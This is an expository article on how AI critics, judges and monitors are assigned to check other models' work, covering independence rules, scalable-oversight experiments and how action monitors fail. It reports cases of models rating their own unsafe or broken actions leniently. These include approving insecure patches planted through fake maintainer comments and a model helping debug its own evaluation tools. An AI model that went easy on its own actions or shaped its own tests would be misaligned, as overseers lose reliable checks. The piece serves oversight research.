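# Assigning AI critics and monitors to model outputs under independence constraints

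## What is being assigned, and what independence means

AI developers and the firms that buy from them increasingly use language models to check the work of other language models. One model may list the bugs in another's code, grade its answers, or stop it before it deletes the wrong files. Someone has to decide which model checks which piece of work. Conference organisers face a similar problem when they assign papers to reviewers, and they have worked out much of the method for solving it. With AI models, the pool of reviewers is tiny, and the reviewers are often related to one another and to the models whose work they check.

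Suppose a company uses five models to write code. A1 and A2 come from one developer, B1 and B2 from a second, and C from a third. Each model writes 100 changes a day, the company wants two reviews of every change, and the only reviewers are the same five models. That makes 1,000 reviews a day, or 200 per model if they share the work evenly. The company could send everything to whichever model reviews best, but that model would also review its own changes. It could forbid self-review, but A2 might still miss A1's mistakes because both were trained on much the same data. If it also forbids reviews between models from the same developer, some models may have far more changes to review than others.

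### Authors, evaluators and reviews

The *author model* is the model that produced the output under review, which may be a piece of code, an answer, a plan or a single action such as a shell command. An *evaluator* is any model that checks another model's output, and a *review* is one evaluator's check of one output. Author and evaluator are roles, and one model can hold both. In the example, A1 writes its own changes and evaluates B1's. In *CSWBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative writing that mixes languages, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both write texts and score them.

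Evaluators differ in what they produce. A *critic* describes the flaws it finds. One already in commercial use is the "rubber duck" in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, it reads a plan, code or tests and sorts its concerns into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions. It cannot edit files, and the main agent decides what to do about its concerns. A *judge* gives a score, a label or a preference between outputs. To evaluate an agent that maintains software documentation, *Mind the Gap* (2026) has three judges label each of the agent's assertions as correct, incorrect or unverifiable, and takes the majority verdict. A *monitor* watches a model's actions and flags or blocks the risky ones.

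### A batch of outputs and a stream of actions

Critics and judges mostly work on a batch. Whoever assigns the reviews has the full list of outputs before the first review starts, and can trade one assignment against another, for example by giving reviewer C fewer of A1's changes to leave room for B1's. If a reviewer fails, another can do the job an hour later, and the only consequence is the delay.

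A monitor usually works on a live stream, where none of this holds. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off area of the machine, and when it wants to do something outside, a separate agent approves or denies the request. Similarly, in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier checks tool calls before they run. In both products the agent waits for the answer. Nobody knows in advance which actions will come, so the assignment has to be a standing rule (this monitor for that author) rather than a schedule. A missed check may also be impossible to make up for later, as when the agent has already deleted something. The system therefore needs a way out when the monitor and the agent reach a deadlock. After three blocks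 in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

The workload also differs between batches and streams. In a batch, it is roughly the number of outputs times the number of reviews for each. In a stream, it depends on how much reaches the monitor. In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and only 720 go to review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a finer filter. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. Everything else gets a quick yes-or-no check, and only flagged actions get a second check with written reasoning. Two reviews by the same monitor can therefore use very different numbers of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which is a reason to measure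 a monitor's load in tokens rather than reviews.

GitHub's critic falls between the two cases. Copilot chooses the critic each time it requests a critique, based on the session's current model, so the critic may change if the user switches models mid-session.

### Four kinds of independence

People call an evaluator "independent" in at least four senses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

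The weakest form is **a different conversation**, in which the evaluator starts a fresh session and does not see the exchange that produced the output. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, calls this context independence. The reviewer works with P(findings | artifact) rather than P(findings | artifact, *G*), where the artifact is the thing under review and *G* is the transcript of its making. This is meant to keep the author's justifications away from the reviewer. Anthropic's monitor applies this only partly, because it has to see some of the conversation to know what the user asked for. The monitor, a classifier, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software strips out the agent's prose and the tool results so that a persuasive but wrong explanation from the agent never reaches the check.

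The next kind of independence is review by **a different model**. This is sometimes hard to verify, because a rule against self-review depends on accurate records of which model wrote each output. Song's 30 test artifacts did not record which model had written them, so the attribution rests on run logs. The reviewer names in the study are the settings Song requested, without confirmation of which version the provider served.

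**A different model family** is a stricter requirement. *Mind the Gap* counts two models as one family when they come from the same developer, which is easy to apply but rather broad. The narrower definition used here also requires that the models share a series or a base model (a general-purpose model that a developer trains further to make more specialised ones). Both definitions miss some related models. One developer can start from another's published base model, or train on text that another's model wrote, and the resulting models will count as separate families despite having a good deal in common.

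In the strongest sense, independence means **errors that are statistically unrelated**, so the chance that two evaluators both miss a flaw equals the product of their separate chances. If each misses one bug in five and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same bug 4% of the time. If they always miss the same bugs, that figure rises to 20% and the second review adds nothing. The same reasoning applies to an author and its evaluator, where the relevant measure is how often the evaluator overlooks a flaw given that the author made it.

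One example shows how each of the first three senses can hold without the next. GPT-5.6-Sol writes a function that calculates payment deadlines by assuming that every day has 24 hours, which is false when the clocks change. A second copy of GPT-5.6-Sol reviews it in a new session, so the conversation is different but the model is the same. GPT-5.6-Terra would be a different model, but *CSWBench* puts it in the same family as Sol. A Claude model would come from a different family, but if both developers trained on the same public code, in which the 24-hour shortcut is common, it may approve the function because it learned the same assumption. The senses also don't form a strict order, since a Claude reviewer that reads Sol's entire conversation is from another family but still fails the weakest test.

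Companies already differ over which sense of independence they adopt. GitHub uses a critic from a different model family. At launch, it paired Claude sessions with a GPT-5.4 critic, arguing that a model reviewing its own work remains limited by the training that shaped the work. A month later, GitHub (2026) added a Claude critic for GPT sessions. OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models as monitors. Trębacz and colleagues defend the separation of *roles*. They argue that the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run. OpenAI went further in the same direction with code review, training its reviewer as part of the Codex models that write code. The argument about roles is good but limited, because it addresses the evaluator's goal and not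 whether the evaluator can notice what the model that produced the output could not.

GitHub, however, slightly overstates the independence when it tells users that they effectively get two independent perspectives. Song points out that using a different model, even one from a different developer, does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests twelve models on Indian financial regulation and uses a judge, phi4-mini, from a family that includes none of the twelve. It calls this judge "cross-model" but explicitly not independent, partly because phi4-mini is small and may be wrong.

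Whoever assigns reviews can look up the conversation, the model and usually the model family beforehand. Finding out whether two models make related errors requires comparing their mistakes on the same items. An *exclusion rule*, which forbids a given evaluator from reviewing a given author model's output, therefore usually names models and families as stand-ins for related errors. The rule is also meant to guard against self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones by others.

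### The human precedents

Institutions that rely on people have long had rules of this kind. ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, hide a submission from any reviewer who has declared a conflict with the author's institution, and count only the last three years of each person's career. ICML also lists personal conflicts, such as family ties and the relationship between a doctoral student and an adviser. *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues, 2022) describes stricter rules for the AI conference AAAI 2021. The organisers barred a reviewer who had written a paper with the author in the previous five years, or more than six papers with the author at any time. They also used publication records to infer who had supervised whom, so that they could keep two students of the same supervisor from reviewing each other.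 That last rule has an obvious analogue in two models trained on the outputs of a third. The time limits carry over less well, because a model's tie to its base does not fade as a collaboration between people does. Auditors have a parallel principle, the separation of duties, under which the person who carries out a transaction is not the one who approves it. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), in which the US Government Accountability Office sets the control standards for federal agencies, places "Segregation of Duties" under the design of control activities. Both precedents deal mainly with motive and opportunity, as with a reviewer who wants a friend's paper accepted or a clerk who could pay himself. They help less with an honest reviewer who makes the same mistake as the author, which is a large part of the worry with AI models.

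### Three requirements that compete

AAAI's statement of the problem carries over to models almost unchanged. Let *x*(*i*, *j*) be 1 if evaluator *j* reviews output *i*, and 0 if not. An acceptable assignment has to meet three requirements together:

- **Exclusion rules.** *x*(*i*, *j*) = 0 wherever a rule forbids evaluator *j* from reviewing the author of output *i*.
- **Enough reviews.** For every output *i*, the sum of *x*(*i*, *j*) over all evaluators equals the required number, two in the example.
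- **Workload caps.** For every evaluator *j*, the sum of *x*(*i*, *j*) over all outputs stays at or below that evaluator's cap, the most it may take on.

Each possible pairing of reviewer and paper has a score for how well the two match, and the organiser picks the assignment with the highest total score among those that meet the requirements. With these requirements alone, a standard network-flow algorithm finds the best assignment quickly. AAAI also wanted, for instance, each paper to have at least one experienced reviewer and no two reviewers who were close collaborators. Leyton-Brown and colleagues penalised assignments that broke these preferences instead of ruling them out, because some papers could not have got enough reviewers if all the preferences had been enforced. The three requirements above still could not be broken for ordinary reviewers.

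AAAI's organisers could forbid a suspicious pairing on thin evidence because they had nearly 10,000 reviewers, and most papers had many who were well qualified. In a pool of five models, however, each exclusion removes a fifth of the reviewers.

If all five of the company's models review well, a schedule can give each model exactly 200 reviews, even with a rule against reviewing one's own family. But suppose that only A1, B1 and C are good enough to review. Changes by A1 and A2 can then go only to B1 and C, changes by B1 and B2 only to A1 and C, and C's own changes only to A1 and B1. Each change needs two reviews and has exactly two permitted reviewers, so A1 and B1 must do 300 reviews each and C must do 400. If each model is capped at 350, no assignment exists, even though the three models together could handle 1,050 reviews and the company needs only 1,000. A1 and B1 each have room for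 50 more reviews, but neither can take over any of C's. If C goes offline, every change by an A or B model has only one permitted reviewer, and raising the caps would not help.

The company then has to compromise, because C cannot do 50 of the reviews. It can raise C's cap, or leave 50 changes with one review each. It can let A1 review 50 of A2's changes, which keeps the ban on self-review but makes an exception to the ban on same-family review. Or it can have B2, a weaker reviewer, join B1 in reviewing 50 of A1's changes, though the two reviewers would then be separate from the author but not from each other.

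Real systems have made most of these concessions. In one of its checks, *CSWBench* drops the GPT judge's scores for texts by GPT models, which leaves those texts with one evaluator instead of two. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* used a small judge to get an unrelated one, and added human adjudication to compensate. Anthropic's monitor belongs to the same family as the agent it monitors. GitHub calls its critic only if a suitable model is available, so some work gets no second opinion. The best concession depends on how much harm a related reviewer does compared with a weak or missing one.

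## What scalable oversight proposals say about who checks whom

*Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot reliably check unaided. Most proposals have models criticise, judge or argue over one another's outputs. They mainly address whether the evaluator is capable enough, and much less whether it is related to the model that produced the output. Few state a rule for which models may check which, so readers usually have to infer it from the design of the experiment.

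### The author, or its twin, as critic

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used one model as both author and critic. The OpenAI team fine-tuned language models to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and trained the same models to decide whether a summary had a flaw, describe the flaw, and rewrite the summary to fix it. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who looked without them. In summaries that other people had written to be misleading, people with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often.

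Saunders and colleagues used one model as both author and critic so that the two would be equally capable. They expected the critic to know about any mistake that the author "knows about". The implied rule is that a critic should know at least as much as the author, and a model critiquing its own work meets it automatically. This doesn't help with mistakes the model doesn't know about, and it doesn't fully work for the others. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the team found no clear sign that the ability to explain flaws was catching up with the ability to detect them. A model may therefore mark an answer as flawed when acting as a judge but fail to name the flaw when acting as a critic.

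In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model, CriticGPT, to critique code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, describe each bug and rate several critiques of the result. The team trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then used it to train CriticGPT. To keep the bugs difficult, contractors had to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

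On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. By a rough extrapolation, an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times the pre-training compute to match CriticGPT, which had specialised training. CriticGPT invented more bugs than people did, but people working with it invented fewer than it did alone.

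CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model, and then received different final training for different jobs. The experiment was unlikely to reveal blind spots that the two shared. People had inserted one set of test bugs, and the other set contained only errors that a person had already noticed. A bug that ChatGPT tended to write but that both CriticGPT and human reviewers overlooked would appear in neither set.

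McAleese and colleagues excluded contractors from rating their own critiques in the evaluation, but set no corresponding rule for models. The precaution was justified, because contractors rated their own bug descriptions during training and typically gave them higher ratings than independent re-raters did.

### Debate and the separate judge

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides between them. The reasoning, as summarised in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025), is that a debater has a motive to tell the truth if it knows that its opponent can catch and refute a lie. Only the judge has to be outside the contest. The two debaters can be copies of one model, because the protocol relies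 on their opposed goals rather than on any difference in training.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested debate on 100 grade-school maths questions. The debaters were Claude and DeepSeek models, some of them with a calculator, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini without one. They measured the advantage of truth, which is how much better an agent does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. In its simplest form this is log *p*(true) − log *p*(false), where each *p* is the probability the judge gives to the answer the agent argues for. If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the advantage is about 0.29. Debate gave truth a larger advantage than any other protocol they tested, including one in which the judge questions a single adviser.

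This judge came from a different developer than every debater, so a ban on same-family review would allow it. But Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues do not propose such a ban, and with only one judge they could not test whether using a different developer's model helped.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did the opposite and took each judge from the same developer as the debaters. A proposer writes a solution and a critic decides whether it agrees. Each then argues its position over two rounds, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. They compared this with "consultancy", in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic responding. They list a single debater model for each pairing, so the proposer and the critic were apparently the same model.

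The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone: debater / judge | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
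| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check what the critic claims. Neither held in the last two pairings. The critic was no better than the judge working alone, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic, so adding a critic can weaken the evaluator that comes after it. In a sample of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts, the model had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

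Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so one critique per output does about as well as a longer exchange with rebuttals and takes less work. The evidence covers only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two conditions from general differences in capability.

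They also describe the critic as independent, but it is only weakly so. It commits to a position before reading the proposer's arguments, but it appears to be the same model as the proposer. Most of its mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions. A critic that shares the proposer's misconceptions would be expected to make such mistakes, but so would one that tends to approve solutions in general. Testing a critic from another developer on the same solutions could have distinguished between these explanations.

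### Weaker models checking stronger ones

Debate still needs a judge that can follow the argument, and the models people most want to check may be far stronger than any model they trust. *Nested oversight* is meant to address this by having a trusted model oversee a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculated how often such a chain would succeed.

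They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting its way, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If an overseer has a rating of *E*<sub>G</sub> in the game and its opponent has *E*<sub>H</sub>, the overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points lower would win about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues also estimated how each role's rating in the game rises with a model's general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. To cover a large gap in general ability, they divide it into equal steps and multiply the overseers' chances of winning at each step. More steps make each contest easier for the overseer but add more chances to fail. If each of four steps succeeds 90% of the time, all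 four succeed 66% of the time.

With the number of steps chosen to give the best result, oversight across a 400-point gap in general ability succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games. All four rates fell when the system being overseen was stronger. In debate, the judge's rating rose with its general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat, but in a game of inspecting code for hidden behaviour, the overseer's rating barely rose.

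Engels and colleagues imply a rule about rank, under which a model that another model has successfully checked may check one slightly stronger than itself. They give no rule about lineage. If a company built the chain from successive versions of its own model, each overseer would be checking its own descendant. Each step also has only one overseer, with no substitute, and every overseer must succeed.

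A weak model has an easier job if it does not have to give the final judgement. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model writes an answer, a weak model criticises it, and the strong model revises it. The critic only needs to suggest a useful direction for the revision, for example by noting that the answer misses a condition. One experiment paired Phi-4-14B with the much smaller Phi-4-mini as critic, on difficult science questions and a test of following instructions. Another paired Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-1.7B on 60 competition maths problems.

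On the maths problems, the strong model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two problems, even though the critic could solve only 40% by itself. On the science questions, first-attempt accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0%, and the share of questions answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts rose from 83.8% to 90.4%. The gains on following instructions were larger, from 61.6% to 72.1% on the first attempt and from 77.8% to 90.8% within 16 attempts.

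The critic does not account for all of these gains, because the strong model also got a second try. Jin and colleagues tested deliberately bad critiques, choosing where possible ones that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On the instruction test, the strong model still reached 88.0% with 16 attempts, compared with 77.8% with no critique or revision, so much of the improvement there probably came from revision itself. But on the science questions, bad critiques erased the gain. The experiment did not test the strong model as its own critic, so it cannot show whether the weak critic was a better choice.

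Jin and colleagues then trained strong models on the useful critiques, keeping a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. That filter works when someone already has the right answers, but often no one does in the situations scalable oversight is meant for.

### Recursive self-critique

*Recursive self-critique* allows a model to review its own work any number of times, provided someone else makes the final judgment. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a model writes two answers to a question, two critiques comparing the answers, and then two critiques of those critiques. A person reads the result and gives the final answer. Wen and colleagues suggest that judging a critique is easier than writing one, much as a manager can assess a subordinate's review of a proof without first working through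 the whole proof.

The idea worked well when people did every step. On school maths questions, 66% of people's direct answers were correct. People who compared two of these answers were right 83% of the time, and people who compared two of those comparisons were right 91% of the time. A majority vote of five direct answers reached only 82%, so more work alone does not explain the improvement.

When models performed every step, the gains were small or absent. Wen and colleagues examined questions that the models often got wrong. When Qwen2.5-14B compared two of its own answers and one was correct, it chose correctly 55.5% of the time, little better than chance. When both were wrong, it produced the right answer 1.1% of the time. Some of this reflects how hard the questions were, and the models are small and old by 2026 standards. But a critic that so rarely finds the right answer when both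 options are wrong adds little where the answering model most needs help.

### Ability against distance

The strongest argument for letting a model check its own work, or that of a model in the same family, is that no other evaluator may be good enough. In the debate experiment, Gemini 3 Flash solved an eighth of the puzzles and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved five-eighths. If a company had only those two models, a ban on self-review would leave Flash to check Pro's solutions, and also banning same-family review would leave no model to check them.

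However, an evaluator with lower overall ability can be the better choice for a particular author. Suppose a model closely related to the author finds 80% of the bugs in other models' code but only 50% of those in the author's, because the two make many of the same mistakes. A weaker, unrelated model finds 60% of the bugs in any model's code. The unrelated model is the better evaluator for this author, even though a ranking by overall ability would place it below the related one.

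Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring, before deployment, whether the critic outperforms the judge on the kind of work they will see. The same test could be run for each pair of author and evaluator. Because it uses the author's real outputs, the result reflects the effect of any blind spots the two share. The test requires outputs whose correctness is known, which are easier to find for code than for work such as research plans.

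None of these experiments directly compares a strong relative with a weaker, unrelated model as reviewers of the same outputs. The closest comparison, by Wen and colleagues, is between people and Qwen2.5-72B. On hard maths questions, people working alone were right 44% of the time and the model was right 63% of the time. When both were shown pairs of the model's answers, people scored 69% and the model 62%, so the people did better as evaluators despite being weaker at the task. The test was small, and on an English exam the two scored nearly the same. People also differ from language models far more than one company's model differs from another's, so the result is suggestive at best.

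The trade-off also depends on whether the reviewer can be overruled. A weak critic does limited damage if a stronger model or a person can reject its bad suggestions, as GitHub's coding agent can with its critic, but nobody can correct a weak judge whose verdict is final. If an unrelated model is available but clearly weaker, it probably makes more sense to use it as a critic than as the final judge.

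### Drexler's case for diversity

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, comes closest to making differences between AI models a design principle. His essay on the "open agency model" divides a large task among systems that propose plans, critics that help select one, agents that carry it out, and monitors that track the results. He wants the evaluation to be "diverse" and "independent", but he adds that the framework describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill them. One large model could in principle fill every role, so the essay gives no rule for assigning models to roles.

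Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adapts a section of his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, recommends having several systems compete to propose answers and having diverse critics look for poor or misleading ones. Systems can be diverse in their history, their objectives and the information developers give them during training. Drexler also recommends limiting which systems communicate with each other.

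Much of Drexler's argument concerns systems that might cooperate against their users, but his advice about training history applies equally to unintentional mistakes. Two critics trained on different material are less likely to share a misconception than two copies of one critic with different instructions. Drexler does not say how different two systems must be before one may check the other, or what to do when the critic whose training differs more is also the weaker one, so whoever assigns reviews would have to decide both.

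### What developers disclose

Developers face the same choice when they test a new model before release, and they describe some of the results in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. One of Anthropic's main tests is an automated audit of a model's behaviour. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of the method used for Claude Mythos Preview, an investigator model puts the new model through simulated scenarios, and a separate judge model scores its behaviour. The audit ran 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 written scenarios and scored roughly 30 aspects of behaviour.

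A separate judge can still belong to the new model's family, which affects how to read its scores. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 did better on this audit than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. If the judge were a Claude model that was equally lenient towards all its relatives, Opus 5's first place would still be accurate, but all four models would look better than they are. Having a judge from another developer score some of the same sessions would help show whether this had happened.

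An evaluated model can also affect its own results without grading any outputs. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who noticed that Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations. In the card, Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tools used to measure it. A rule that only bars models from grading their own outputs would not cover this case. The developer would also need to record which models wrote or repaired the test code, and have a different model or a person review those changes.

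## What goes wrong when a model reviews its own work

A model reviewing its own work can score it too leniently or miss its mistakes. Suppose GPT-5.6-Sol reviews its payment function from the earlier example. If Sol notices the 24-hour assumption and still gives the function 9 out of 10, it is being lenient. If it never notices the assumption, the problem isn't leniency, and stricter scoring instructions won't help.

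### Leniency towards its own actions

*Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured it by keeping the action the same and changing where it appeared. In the neutral version, the user supplied the action in a new conversation. In the other versions, the action appeared in the model's own earlier turn before the model was asked to rate it, or the model produced and rated the action in a single reply. They report testing ten models but list eleven, all from 2025 or earlier.

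The clearest result comes from patches that GPT-5 wrote for real software bugs and then rated. Test suites showed which patches worked. AUROC here is the chance that GPT-5 rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one, and guessing would give 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its own earlier turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The score fell mostly because ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones.

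Self-attribution also changed how models rated unsafe actions. Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that posed as notes from the project's maintainers and asked for insecure changes. They then kept the patches in which the model had complied. In one setting, self-attribution made a monitor five times as likely to approve such a patch. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were a fifth to a tenth as common.

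Simply telling a model that it wrote the patch did not have this effect. When the patch was shown in a new conversation and only the stated author changed, a model's average ratings typically differed by at most half a point on a ten-point scale. The large shifts came when the model had written the patch and it appeared in the model's own part of the conversation. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it answered did not consistently reduce these shifts.

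This makes a self-monitor hard to test. A developer usually assembles a fixed set of labelled actions, written by people or other models, and inserts each one where the monitor's own action would normally appear. The format then matches real use, but the bias mostly depends on the monitor having produced the action itself, which it did not. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in both self-attributing formats. That comparison changes the monitor as well as the authorship, but across all the model pairs Khullar and colleagues tested on code, the bias appeared mainly when a model rated its own work.

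Suppose broken patches score around 3 out of 10 on the fixed test, and the developer blocks everything below 5. If the monitor gives its own broken patches a 6, they all get through, and the developer could not have predicted this from the test. In a better test, the monitor rates actions it has just produced, while a test suite or a person establishes which were good. Fixed examples can sometimes reveal the bias too, since ratings also shifted on 200 computer-use scenarios that the monitors had not produced. All of these experiments used short exchanges, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours.

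### Preference for its own answers

A model acting as a judge can also favour its own answers, even in a new conversation with all names removed. This self-preference is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones.

In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol in which each of 12 models writes 35 questions, answers all 420, and scores every model's answers from 1 to 10 without seeing who wrote them. The ranking excludes each model's scores for itself, which leaves 55,440 judgments. To compare the scores with known facts, the team repeated the exercise on 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Across the 12 models, the scores models received from their peers correlated with accuracy at 0.904, compared with 0.538 for the scores they gave themselves.

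That is a good reason to leave self-scores out of a ranking, but not all of the gap is due to self-preference. Each peer score averages eleven judges, whereas each self-score comes from one. If some judges are stricter than others, averaging evens out much of that difference in the peer scores but none of it in the self-scores. Most models scored themselves higher than their peers did, but several scored themselves the same or lower. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score itself higher because it recognises its own answer, favours its own style, or scores every model generously.

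A medical study gets round the problem of answer quality by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that practising doctors had asked, and then had the same eight rank all the answers to each question without names. For each answer, they calculated

*D* = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the author's own judge).

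If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and its author places it second, *D* is 2. A strong answer does not get a higher *D* just for being strong, because every judge ranks the same text.

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on the reported averages, Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7, while the others ranked them at about 4.7. The seven other judges include a second model from the same family as the model that wrote the answer, so if models also favour answers from their own family, the true figures may be somewhat higher.

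Other measures would have given quite a different picture. Claude Opus 5 would have looked extremely biased toward its own answers if only its own rankings had been counted, because it placed them above 99.4% of their rivals. The other judges also put Opus 5 well ahead, and its *D* was only 0.97. Raw scores would have made GPT-5.6 Terra look biased against its own answers, which it scored 0.75 points lower than other judges did on a five-point scale, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of their rivals. Ranks are the safer measure here because a judge's strictness doesn't affect the order in which it places the answers.

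The preference did not depend on the scoring criteria. It still averaged 1.26 places when Ansari and colleagues removed them for 100 of the questions. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the preference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the results can't show who is right when Sol and the other judges disagree about Sol's answers.

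If names and criteria aren't responsible, the most likely cause is something in the writing, such as style, formatting or the kind of evidence a model tends to cite. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested models on work that contained none of their own writing. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story ingredients, such as an event or a setting. They then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale. The models chose differently enough that a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

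Seven of the ten judges gave higher average scores to their own selections. But the difference was 0.003 points after Chae and colleagues adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With those two included, the difference was 0.181 points, which was statistically significant in the main analysis but not when the effect was allowed to vary between judges. Choosing story ingredients is an unusual task, so the result may not carry over to code or medicine. Still, it fits the idea that judges in the medical study were responding to the text and not to the choices behind it.

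### Bias or poor judgement?

Much of this research faces a more basic objection. A judge that picks its own wrong answer over a correct one may just be bad at judging that question, rather than biased toward its own work. That would be unsurprising, since it got the question wrong in the first place.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, propose a control for this. Suppose a judge gets a maths problem wrong, and then votes for its own answer over a correct one with probability 0.5. Now replace its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. If the judge still votes for the wrong answer with probability 0.5, it is guessing. Only the excess counts as self-preference:

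excess = *P*(votes for its own worse answer) − *P*(votes for another model's worse answer),

with the same question and the same better answer on the other side each time.

They applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4% of the originally measured self-preference remained. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

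The average hides large differences between judges, as these results from Roytburg and colleagues show:

| Judge | Task | Average probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Competition maths (MATH-500) | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
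| Llama 3.1 8B | Competition maths (MATH-500) | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

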